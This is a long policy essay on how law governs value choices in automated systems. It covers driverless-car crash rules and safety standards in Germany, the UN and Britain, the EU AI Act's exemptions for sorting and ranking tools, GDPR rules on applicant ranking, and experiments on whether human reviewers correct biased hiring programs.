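Suppose a car cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, each of three pedestrians has a 10% chance of dying. If it swerves, a cyclist has a 20% chance of dying. Staying in lane causes 0.3 deaths on average and swerving causes 0.2, so a program that minimises deaths will swerve. A program that minimises the highest risk to any one person will stay in its lane, because 10% is lower than 20%. The programmers have to decide which is fairer, and either program would comply with the ban.

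Some features are hard to classify. A cyclist wearing a helmet is more likely to survive a collision, so a program that minimises deaths might steer towards her rather than a cyclist without one. A helmet is probably not a personal characteristic in the way age is, but it seems perverse to put people at greater risk because they took precautions. Kriebitz and colleagues raise the case of a pedestrian crossing the road illegally, and question whether obeying the law is a personal characteristic comparable to ethnicity or age. The act does not settle this.

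The ban also applies to how a program weighs people, not to how well it protects them. A car whose cameras recognise small pedestrians later than tall ones will brake later for children, even if its program contains no rule about age. The general duty to avoid and reduce damage may cover this fault, but it does not specify how reliably the car must recognise people or how large a difference between children and adults is acceptable.

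Investigators might struggle to reconstruct the choice after a crash. Section 1g of the act requires the car's keeper to store data about accidents and near misses, including position, speed, acceleration and software version. The list does not expressly include the other manoeuvres the program evaluated or the risk it assigned to each.

Germany has little practical experience with driverless cars. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, manufacturers had not introduced them in significant numbers by May 2026. Many cities were testing them in public transport, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year.

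Even if driverless cars become common, few of their journeys will end in a choice between two victims. But they will pass cyclists every day, and each time the program will determine how much room to leave. Leaving less room saves the passengers time and puts more of the risk on the cyclist. Point (c) does not apply to the choice of how much room to leave, because the car could avoid the danger by slowing down.

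## Fifth view: judge the machine's overall safety, not its moral choices

German law forbids driverless cars from weighing certain factors when they cannot avoid a crash. The UN's new rules and British law start instead with whether the car drives safely enough overall. On this view, regulators should measure how often cars crash and how badly people get hurt, and leave the choices inside the program to the manufacturer.

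### Why look at crashes instead of choices?

Dilemmas are rare, so a rule about them cannot save many people. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads, ten of them in crashes where a car had to hit one person or another. Even a perfect rule for those crashes would save fewer than ten lives, because the car would still hit somebody. Software that prevented a fifth of the other 990 deaths would save 198 lives.

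Better driving also makes dilemmas rarer. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres every second, so a car that detects a child one second earlier can often stop instead of having to swerve. Earlier detection also helps in ordinary emergencies, where nobody disputes what the car should do.

Human driving leaves much room for improvement. Human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on British safety rules. A computer would not prevent all of those collisions, since it makes its own errors, but it does not drive drunk or fall asleep.

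Finally, a regulator can measure safety by comparing injuries per mile, but nobody can count a car's correct moral choices before agreeing on which ones are correct. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are much rarer. Suppose human drivers kill five people per billion miles. Over 56.7 million miles, they would have about a three-in-four chance of killing nobody, so a driverless fleet's record of no deaths over that distance would prove little. The fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death before chance became an unlikely explanation. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to kill three people and would have about a 5% chance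 of killing nobody.

### What the UN adopted in June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, one under each of two treaties. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

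Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The global regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each country in the 1998 agreement has to start its own process to decide how much of it to adopt.

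Both sets of rules require a system to be free of unreasonable risk. The system must also, "as a general concept", be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the Department for Transport's quotation from Regulation 185. A manufacturer shows this through a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence.

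Suppose a company wants approval for a shuttle that carries passengers around a town centre. It first specifies the conditions in which the shuttle will drive, such as particular streets, speeds below 50 km/h and no snow, and then identifies the hazards, such as a cyclist without lights at dusk. It claims that the shuttle will detect such a cyclist in time to stop, and supports the claim with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. The authority can question the evidence or ask for further tests. Once the shuttle is in service, the company has to monitor it and report dangerous incidents.

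This is less of a measurement than the argument for the fifth view suggests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reports that the co-chair of the drafting group told governments the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and later monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would themselves explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and no method would count as better than another.

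Carmakers and consumer advocates both dislike the vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, complains that the human-driver standard "lacks objective measurement criteria" and thinks writing it into law would be premature. Consumer Reports (2026) calls the comparison with human drivers insufficient by itself, and fears that safety cases in the United States could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent checks them.

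More precise tests are possible for simple kinds of driving. An earlier UN regulation, on systems that keep a car in its lane, contains mathematical models of a competent driver. If another car cuts in, the models help show whether such a driver could have avoided a collision. Such a model is much harder to build for a town centre, where a good driver may have to guess whether a pedestrian looking at her phone is about to step off the kerb.

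### The clause on unavoidable collisions

The draft global regulation says that when a car cannot avoid a crash, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity", as quoted by Sidley. The clause does not specify how to compare harm to one person with harm to another. In the previous section's example of three pedestrians and a cyclist, swerving is the less severe option if severity is measured by expected deaths, but staying in lane is less severe if it is measured by the greatest danger to any one person.

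Published summaries of the UN rules include no equivalent of Germany's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the changes made between April and June 2026 were mostly editorial, apart from some to data recording and to what a system does when it can no longer drive normally. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists the drafting group's topics for later work, which include remote assistance and connectivity but not choices between people. The full text may contain more on fairness than these summaries show, because some respondents to a British consultation said the draft UN rules already dealt with equality and fairness.

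The UN drafters did run into one question about whose interests count. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed amending paragraph 2.21 to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours that a system should be able to handle, but some experts asked whether the change would oblige cars to respond to insects. The drafters agreed to look at the proposal again in July. Germany openly answered part of the question of whose interests count when it put human life first.

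Another clause in the draft, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", looks absolute. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that no driver can promise this, because sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. Much depends on what counts as causing a collision. If a car passes a cyclist very closely and she swerves into it to avoid a pothole, one investigator might blame the swerve and another the narrow gap. Guidance proposed to the drafting group would require a manufacturer whose system played a part in a crash during testing to show, before approval, that it had dealt with the causes. For crashes after approval, the guidance refers to the law of the country where they happen.

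### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a car to pass a "self-driving test" before it may drive itself on public roads. The manufacturer must have designed or adapted the car to travel autonomously, and the car must be able to do so safely and legally. To judge whether it is safe, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The government must write these principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads will be safer with them than without them.

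The statement is still a draft. The government published it on 17 June 2026 and consulted on it until 9 September, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027.

The draft sets the standard at careful and competent driving, although the act would have allowed a higher one. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding more than the UN does would delay cars that could save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence said the standard is unambitious for a machine that never gets distracted.

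The draft contains no numerical target, such as a percentage by which crashes must fall. The department says British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police data is unreliable. It also says the results for a target based on injuries would come too late to help with authorisation, because it takes years of driving to know whether a vehicle has met it. Instead, the draft lists ten principles about behaviour, including keeping control of the vehicle, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather.

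The principles do cover fairness between road users. Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, including by "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 is that they should show consideration around people at greater risk, including children, older adults, disabled people, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A British self-driving car could therefore slow down more for an 80-year-old than for a 30-year-old. That would not conflict with the idea behind Germany's ban on weighing people by age, because slowing down protects the older pedestrian without endangering anyone else.

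In a companion paper, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department reports that 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question in the call for evidence wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Some pointed out that sensors may miss children because they are short, or fail to recognise wheelchair users. Opponents argued that the UN rules already covered the subject, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety.

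The act builds on a 2022 report by the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, which already raised this worry in a section on "equity in the distribution of risk". Even in its final form, though, principle 6 will be something for the transport secretary to consider, and a car could be authorised without a separate pass mark for fairness.

### The American federal position

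The United States supported the UN rules but has no comparable federal regulation for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, which by law must be objective. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects once the cars are on the road, and it requires companies to report certain crashes. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

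NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). It has since been working on voluntary guidance. A paper it submitted to the UN drafting group in October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists possible chapters on safety cases, work zones, behaviour after a crash and a dozen other subjects. None of the chapter titles refers to how a car should spread risk among road users.

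### Why the AI Act reaches cars only through other laws

The EU AI Act's main high-risk duties do not apply to driverless cars, even though their software can kill people. The cars' safety components do count as high-risk under the Act's product route, because cars need type approval. But the vehicle laws are in Section B of Annex I, and under Article 2(2) only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by that section.

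Those duties are supposed to reach cars later, through vehicle law. Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act amended two EU vehicle regulations so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes new rules on AI safety components. The articles set no deadline, and the Commission can take a requirement into account without copying it. The Commission adopted its existing type-approval rules for driverless vehicles in 2022, two years before the Act became law.

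A sensible reason for this arrangement is that cars already go through a detailed approval process, and a second one for their software could produce conflicting demands about the same brakes. The exemption covers only AI in the vehicle, so a system that a carmaker uses to rank job applicants is still high-risk, as it would be at any other employer.

The AI Act therefore adds little, for now, to what vehicle law requires of a car's value choices. But even if the testing duties in Article 9 applied, they would not settle how to divide risk between a passenger and a cyclist.

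### Fifty injuries, shared three ways

A self-driving car distributes risk even when nothing goes wrong. If it overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, giving her more room moves it closer to oncoming traffic. Waiting behind her delays the passengers and may tempt the driver behind to overtake dangerously. The program makes choices like this many times a day, and although hardly any of them end in a crash, over millions of journeys they affect who gets hurt.

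Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 100 people a year. Three manufacturers each offer a fleet that would replace all of the city's cars and halve that number.

| Serious injuries a year | Car occupants | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Fleet B | 5 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Fleet C | 11 | 20 | 19 | 50 |

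The following three fleets would get the same result on a test of total harm. Fleet A halves the injuries in every group. Fleet B makes car occupants much safer but passes cyclists so closely that it injures five more of them a year than human drivers did. Fleet C makes everyone safer, but it saves 29 car occupants and only one cyclist.

Koopman and Widen object to judging driverless cars by net harm alone for this reason. They accept that the cars should cause less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, but they add other criteria, such as not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. They also warn the industry that it could lose public trust if it neglects these criteria.

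Britain's principle 6 would give the transport secretary a reason to reject fleet B, because the risk to cyclists rises by a quarter. Its manufacturer could reply that five extra injuries are not "disproportionate" when 35 car occupants escape injury, and the draft does not define the word. Fleet C is harder to challenge because it raises no group's risk, even though cyclists get almost none of the benefit. Cyclists could point to fleet A as evidence that their injuries could have been halved, but principle 6 does not expressly require a comparison with a fairer design.

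Car occupants could complain about fleet A in the same way. It injures nine more of them a year than fleet C does, and they may have paid for the cars. The injury totals alone do not show which complaint is stronger. Someone might side with the cyclists because they create less danger for other people, or because they have no airbags, but these are moral reasons that a test of overall safety leaves out.

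### A planner with its weights written down

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built a planning program that makes this choice explicit. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp described it in 2023 in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. Christoph Lütge, a member of Germany's Ethics Commission, co-wrote an earlier paper on the approach.

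A driverless car continually generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and follows the one with the lowest cost. The Munich program estimates the risk that each path creates for each person nearby, by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. Then it combines these risks. In simplified form, the cost of a path is:

cost = *w*₁ × total risk + *w*₂ × inequality of risk + *w*₃ × danger to the worst-off person

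The three weights, *w*₁ to *w*₃, determine how much each consideration matters. The full version also factors in who is responsible for the danger and sets a maximum acceptable risk.

Invented numbers can illustrate the earlier example of the cyclist on the narrow road, with one passenger in the car. If the car leaves a wide gap, the passenger and the cyclist each have a risk of 3 units. If it leaves a narrow gap, the passenger's risk falls to 1 and the cyclist's rises to 4. The narrow gap has the lower total, 5 against 6, so a program that minimises only total risk will choose it.

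Let *w*₁ be 1, ignore the third term and measure inequality as the difference between the two risks. The total for the wide gap is still 6, because the difference is zero. The total for the narrow gap is 5 + 3*w*₂. The car will therefore leave the wide gap if *w*₂ is above one-third and the narrow gap if it is below. Like the lender's cut-off, *w*₂ is a number that somebody has to choose, and nobody can work it out from data about cyclists.

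The researchers tested the program in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and published the code, so others can change the weights and see how the car's behaviour changes. In the university's example, a car is behind a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. If the situation is unclear, the car waits to overtake until the risk to everyone is acceptable. Simulations like these show that a car can follow such a formula, but not which weights are fair or how accurately a real car would estimate the risks from its sensor data.

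A regulator could ask manufacturers to disclose how much weight their programs give to each road user's safety, but this would work only for programs that have such weights. Some companies train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to drive by imitating human drivers. The network may contain no single number for how much a cyclist's safety matters, though it will leave her some room when overtaking. To find out how it distributes risk, the regulator would have to observe how it drives, for instance by measuring the gap in 10,000 overtakes.

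### What a regulator could say in reply

The best reply is that everyone may gain so much that it matters less how the gains are divided. The Department for Transport reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. These figures come from one company in the United States and may not hold elsewhere. But if self-driving cars in Britain achieved the same reductions, cyclists would have little reason to prefer human drivers, even though pedestrians had gained slightly more.

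Delay would also hurt people. Suppose the city refuses fleet C until its manufacturer can match the distribution of fleet A, and this takes a year. Human drivers will injure 100 people in that year, while fleet C would have injured 50. In return, the city will later shift nine injuries a year from cyclists to car occupants, without reducing the total. Few cyclists would want to wait, since human drivers would injure one more cyclist that year than fleet C would. The city might avoid the choice by allowing fleet C on condition that the manufacturer improves its treatment of cyclists in a later software update.

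Regulators can also point out that traffic law already distributes some of the risk. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. Under principle 1 of the draft, self-driving vehicles should follow the code. A car that could not leave 1.5 metres would have to wait, even if its passengers wanted it to overtake. This rule is easier to check than a formula, and it applies to human drivers too. But it sets only a minimum for one manoeuvre, and a program has to choose a speed and position in thousands of situations where the code gives no figure.

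For everything else, regulators would have to monitor cars in service. Several respondents in Britain wanted incident data broken down by type of road user, which would expose fleet B quickly and fleet C eventually. The department is still working out what to measure. Learning anything about deaths would take a long time. If one in 20 of the people killed on the roads is a cyclist, it would take 12 billion miles to assess cyclist deaths, compared with the 600 million that were enough for deaths overall.

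Injuries are more common than deaths, so the regulator could get an answer sooner by counting them, but only if it also knew how much people cycled. Some respondents warned that people who distrust driverless cars might change how they travel. If half the city's cyclists gave up because they were afraid of fleet B, cyclist injuries might fall from 25 to about 13 a year. That is fewer than the 20 under human drivers, even though fleet B would be just as dangerous as before to those who still cycled.

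## Does sorting and ranking people count as deciding about them?

Many programs affect people's chances by sorting applications into folders or ranking them, while staff decide whom to accept or refuse. The laws described so far differ on whether this counts. Colorado's act lists ranking as one of the ways a program can influence a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a ranking only if the ranking almost entirely determines the result. The EU AI Act lists several kinds of sorting as high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, but exempts programs that do only minor or preparatory work. A developer therefore needs to know which kinds of sorting are minor.

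### Four ways through the filter

Under Article 6(3), as quoted by the legal blog network LexBlog, a system with a use listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the system has to meet at least one of four conditions. The developer does not have to prove the absence of risk separately.

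| Condition | An example that qualifies | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Evaluating which applicants are suitable |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a decision that an official has already made | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding anomalies in how a teacher has marked | Replacing the marks without proper human review |
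| Preparing for an assessment | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to do about the claim |

The second condition is narrower than it sounds. Legislators wrote "improve" rather than "review", and the draft treats that choice as deliberate. A program may make an official's refusal letter clearer, but it may not change the recipient's legal or economic position.

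The third condition allows a program to do more. It may compare a finished decision with earlier ones and prompt an official to think again, as long as it explains the discrepancy and the official reconsiders all the evidence. It must not propose a new result using criteria it has worked out from past decisions.

The draft interprets all four conditions narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets them in light of the general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. This requirement brings back the question of influence, which a fixed list of uses was supposed to avoid.

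### "Useful" and "less useful"

Paragraph 93 of the draft guidelines comes closest to defining a value-laden act by a machine. It excludes systems that "perform a value judgement of data relevant for decision-making" from the first condition. Examples include marking data as "useful" or "less useful" for the person making the assessment, and giving it a score or a rank. The European Commission expects such systems to affect the assessment too broadly to count as procedural.

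The draft illustrates this with a program that handles visa files. The program can pass the filter if it scans each file, converts the pages to text, places items in fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. It fails if it ranks documents by merit, hides any of them, labels them as more or less useful, suggests next steps, or assesses whether the applicant is credible.

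"Value" in this passage means value to the official reading the file. That is different from weighing people's interests, but the two are connected. Suppose a file contains 40 documents, the program marks 30 of them "less useful", and a busy official reads only the other ten. The official cannot see from the label that the developers had to choose how confident the program must be before applying it, and so had to decide whether it is worse to waste two minutes of an official's time or to have the official miss the letter showing that the applicant has a job to go home to.

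The passage has some odd results if read as a general definition. A program that scored the sharpness of each scan would be attributing a score to data, even though the score wouldn't assess the applicant's case. The words "relevant for decision-making" probably exclude such a program, unless the office ignores blurred documents.

### Recommendations, profiles and split systems

Paragraph 108 applies a similar test to preparatory tasks. A program may give officials general information, such as the residence rules and any internal guidance on applying them. It may not evaluate the particular claim or make a recommendation about it, because under the draft such an output "plays a decisive role".

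This is too strong as a description of how officials behave, since an official can read a recommendation and ignore it. It makes more sense as a rule for developers, who must classify a program before anyone has used it. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the Court of Justice relied on a finding about what banks did with low scores.

A system with a listed use that performs profiling cannot pass the filter, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because a program can do that without predicting or concluding anything about them. According to the draft, customs software that assesses the risk of a shipment does not profile anyone either if it evaluates the goods.

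Almost any ranking of people by merit is profiling, so the bar would keep a program that ranks job applicants in the high-risk tier even without paragraph 93. The "value judgement" passage matters more where a program ranks documents or evidence, as in the visa office.

The bar also protects people other than applicants. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses a program to find departures from its usual hiring pattern. The program is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics. A similar audit of anonymised past decisions is not high-risk. This distinction casts doubt on one of the Act's own examples, a program that looks for anomalies in one teacher's marking, because the program may well be evaluating that teacher's performance at work.

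The European Commission judges a system split into modules as a whole, so a module that would be exempt on its own can lose its exemption. The draft exempts a program that organises CV information into a searchable database for recruiters. If the developer connects that database to a program that ranks applicants, the combination is high-risk. A procedural module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not feed into or structure the assessment of anyone's case.

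Software that converts handwritten letters to text may misread some applicants' handwriting, and a ranking program would then score those applicants on garbled sentences. A recruiter reading the same text would at least notice that something had gone wrong.

### Can a folder favour anyone?

The visa program that passes the filter also makes choices. Somebody decided which folders to create, and the program decides which folder each document goes in. It could file a cousin's letter offering the applicant a place to stay for two weeks under "travel itinerary" or "supporting evidence", and an official who opens only one of those folders may miss the letter.

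The draft allows a program to mark documents as duplicates only if they are exact copies. Bank statements for March and April may look nearly identical, but an applicant needs both to show a steady income. A program that treated documents as duplicates when they were 95% alike might mark the April statement as a copy of the March one. The stricter rule avoids this mistake but leaves the official with more repeated pages to read.

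Another exempt program flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them. Suppose the form has separate boxes for a first name and a surname, and a woman who has only one name leaves a box empty. The office keeps sending her form back. Whoever set up the program had to decide whether returning a good form is worse than letting a bad one through, just as the lender had to weigh two errors in setting its cut-off. The mistake may delay her by several weeks, even though the program never evaluated her.

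Comparing decisions with past practice can also favour some people. If teachers at a school have always taken marks off for dialect spellings and one of them stops, the program will flag her marking as an anomaly. The comparison can't show whether she or her colleagues marked fairly.

The order of a list can change what people choose. *Order Effects and Employment Decisions* reports a nationwide experiment in Ecuador, where teachers applied for jobs through an online platform. Some saw the vacancies in alphabetical order, while others saw hard-to-staff schools first. Both lists gave the same information and marked the hard-to-staff schools with an icon. Teachers who saw those schools first were more likely to apply to them, to make one their first choice and to end up with a job in one. The experiment studied people choosing employers, so it does not measure what recruiters would do, but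 it suggests that alphabetical order helps whoever comes early in the alphabet.

Therefore, probably no way of sorting people is entirely free of values. Even random order, which comes closest, reflects a decision to give everyone an equal chance of coming first.

The European Commission accepts in its draft that "certain risks might remain" in an exempt system. Its test is whether the program affects the substance of the decision. On this reading, an exempt program may record what a document is but may not assess how much it should count. The official still has the whole file and can move a document that was put in the wrong folder. A regulator can also check fairly easily whether a program hides or scores documents, whereas measuring how every folder affects decisions would take an experiment for each product.

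That is a reasonable place to draw the line when the official reads the whole file. It works less well when there are so many files that most will go unread, because then the ranking alone can exclude people.

### A thousand applications and fifty readings

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and 100 of them would do it well. A program ranks the applicants by predicted job performance, and staff read only the top 50 applications, which include 30 of the strong applicants. At five minutes per application, this takes just over four hours instead of 83. The program is good at its task, since strong applicants are about eight times as common in the top 50 as among the rest, but staff never read the applications of the other 70 strong applicants.

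Under the AI Act the ranker is high-risk. The draft describes a nearly identical tool that gives recruiters a list such as "top 5 candidates" and lets them override it. That tool is still high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to the decision. The European Commission explains that analysing and filtering applications form a continuum, and that analysis which influences who reaches the next stage works as filtering in practice. The ranker could not qualify for the exemption from high-risk status anyway, because it evaluates and profiles every applicant.

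The developer will therefore have to test the program if it reaches the market after the testing duty takes effect in December 2027. Testing benefits the 950 applicants ranked below the top 50 as much as it benefits the top 50, for example if it reveals that the program underrates people who changed career. The Act also requires the developer to design the program for human oversight, but this does not oblige the employer to open application 51.

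Article 22 of the GDPR applies differently to the two groups of applicants. If staff properly consider each of the top 50 applications, those decisions are not solely automated. The other 950 people are rejected without anyone looking at their applications. If the employer runs the program itself, these rejections are probably automated decisions in the ordinary sense, like the online recruitment in recital 71.

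If an outside company supplies the ranking, that company may also be responsible under the CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The Court treated a score as a decision when it plays "a determining role" in what a third party does. Low scores there almost always led to refusal, and here a rank below 50 always leads to rejection. The Court did not accept SCHUFA's defence that it only did preparatory work for someone else's decision, a defence the ranking company could also raise.

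The employer could still argue that a person decided to stop at 50. But that person chose the number before anyone had looked at the applications, and did not consider any of the people it would exclude. The employer could also argue that nobody rejected the other 950 applicants, who never heard back. That argument is weak too, because the CJEU reads "decision" broadly and an applicant who gets no reply is as badly off as one who gets a refusal.

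The third argument is better because a rank depends on who else applied, while a credit score is at least nominally about one person. The applicant in 51st place might have come 20th for the same job a month earlier. Article 22 probably still covers the ranking, since the effect on her is the same, but the ranking is harder to explain. The company can hardly tell her what would have got her application read without referring to the 50 people above her.

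No EU court has ruled on a case like this one, as far as public records show. The closest official answer comes from Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose program labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. In another example, a recruiter weighs every candidate's answers as well as the ranking, so the rules on solely automated decisions don't apply. The ICO says human involvement in designing the scoring is not enough, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

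The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. The regulator based its findings on more than 30 employers who spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed that their tools only supported human decisions. This was not an audit, and employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than the rest.

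| Rule | The 50 whom staff read | The other 950 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered |
| Article 22 GDPR | Not covered, if staff properly consider each application | Probably covered |
| California's regulations | Not covered, if the reader meets the three conditions for human involvement | Probably covered |
| Colorado's act | Covered, if the rank affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor | Covered |

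If Article 22 covers the 950 applicants, the employer needs one of the article's exceptions. The most likely is the one for contracts, but 1,000 applications may not be enough to make the ranking program necessary, as that exception requires. If the exception did apply, each of the 950 could ask for a human to intervene. If they all asked, reading their applications would take another 79 hours, and the program would have saved the employer no reading time. Few would ask, though, because most applicants do not know where they ranked.

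Suppose instead that the program sorts the applications by time of arrival and staff read the first 50. The program doesn't evaluate anyone, so it would probably pass the filter as a narrow procedural task, if such a simple program counted as AI at all. But 950 applications still go unread, and a nurse who applied after a night shift may have lost her place to someone with a free morning. Article 22 might cover her, since it applies to automated processing "including profiling", not just to profiling. However, recital 71 refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and the time she applied is barely a personal aspect.

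### What rank does to the people who get read

The order can also affect the 50 applicants whom staff do read. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked 142 people recruited online to choose candidates for ten jobs, picking one or three from each list of 10 or 20 invented candidates. If a candidate's place in the list had made no difference, half the choices would have come from the bottom half. Instead, the bottom half received 31% of choices for jobs where the candidates were similar and 18% where they varied more. These figures overstate the effect of position, because the lists generally placed stronger candidates higher.

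Comparing two ways of ordering the candidates avoids most of that problem. The researchers designed the European and non-European candidates to be equally strong as groups, then merged them into a single list. When the method favoured Europeans for the higher places, a non-European's chance of selection was 22% lower than a European's. When it favoured non-Europeans, the gap shrank to 1%. Even then, non-Europeans had no advantage over Europeans, so something besides the order also influenced the participants.

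Participants also chose from the bottom half more often when they could see full profiles (27% of the time) than when they had to click for details (22%). Telling them that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference. They were not professional recruiters and compared at most 20 candidates, so Fabris and colleagues tested a milder situation than that of a recruiter facing 1,000 applications.

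The length of a list can change how good a given rank looks. Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or fourth out of 16* describes eight experiments with more than 4,400 participants, who judged ranked options mainly by their distance from the top. A candidate ranked second out of eight often seemed more impressive than one ranked fourth out of 16, although both are in the top 25%. The effect extended to hiring decisions. A recruiter who thinks this way will mostly notice the 39 people ahead of an applicant ranked 40th out of 1,000, even though that applicant is in the top 4%.

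These findings support the Commission's view that ranking is more than a procedural task, because an order can influence a reader who is free to disregard it. An employer could easily reduce that influence by hiding the ranks and shuffling the top 50 applications separately for each reader, so that no applicant always came first. The readers would lose whatever the ranking correctly predicted about the differences between those 50 people, and the other 950 applications would remain unread.

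## Does human review change who decided?

Article 22 of the GDPR and California's regulations generally do not cover applicants whose files a person properly considers. Staff read 50 of the applications, so those applicants lose some rights, which is fair only if the person who read each file really made the decision.

Defenders of human review expect the reviewer to contribute to the decision. A loan officer, for example, can find out why an applicant missed two payments, and she has to answer for the result. A lending case study from the Berlin research institute HIIG describes human judgement as indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Critics think the reviewer often just approves the machine's choice. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that AI developers offer "a human in the loop" as reassurance, while few people examine what that human does.

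A person can be necessary to a decision without affecting its content. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a reviewer who must approve every result to a gate, since nothing happens without her, and one who can step in but need not to a switch. A clerk who must approve all 300 of a lender's refusals is a gate for each of them, but if she would have approved whatever the program sent her, the program made the decisions.

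Researchers can test whether a program influences human reviewers by giving them different recommendations about similar applicants. If the reviewers' choices follow the recommendations, the program has determined at least part of the outcome.

### Professionals who knew the program could discriminate

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 other people. They had added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work, and had decided how much of an investment to return to a lender as a stand-in for repaying a loan.

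The researchers used these results to train two kinds of program. The "generic" kind considered gender and nationality, and gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with help from a generic program, a fair program or none, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

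The warning did not make participants more sceptical. They followed the generic programs as readily as the fair ones, but did not follow either kind very closely. Even when a program clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most would have earned more by always following the program.

The programs still changed who got chosen. Professionals without a program slightly favoured women. With a fair program this preference disappeared, and with a generic one it became a preference for men. The generic programs also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair ones did not remove the existing bias over nationality. The reviewers did not simply approve the programs' recommendations, but on average the program still determined which sex had the advantage.

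The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone "is insufficient to prevent discrimination". The reviewers also had no say in one of the main value choices. In the hiring task, leaving out gender and nationality lowered the program's measured accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5%. Before any professional saw a pair of applicants, someone had to decide whether to accept that loss.

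### Four minutes and five CVs

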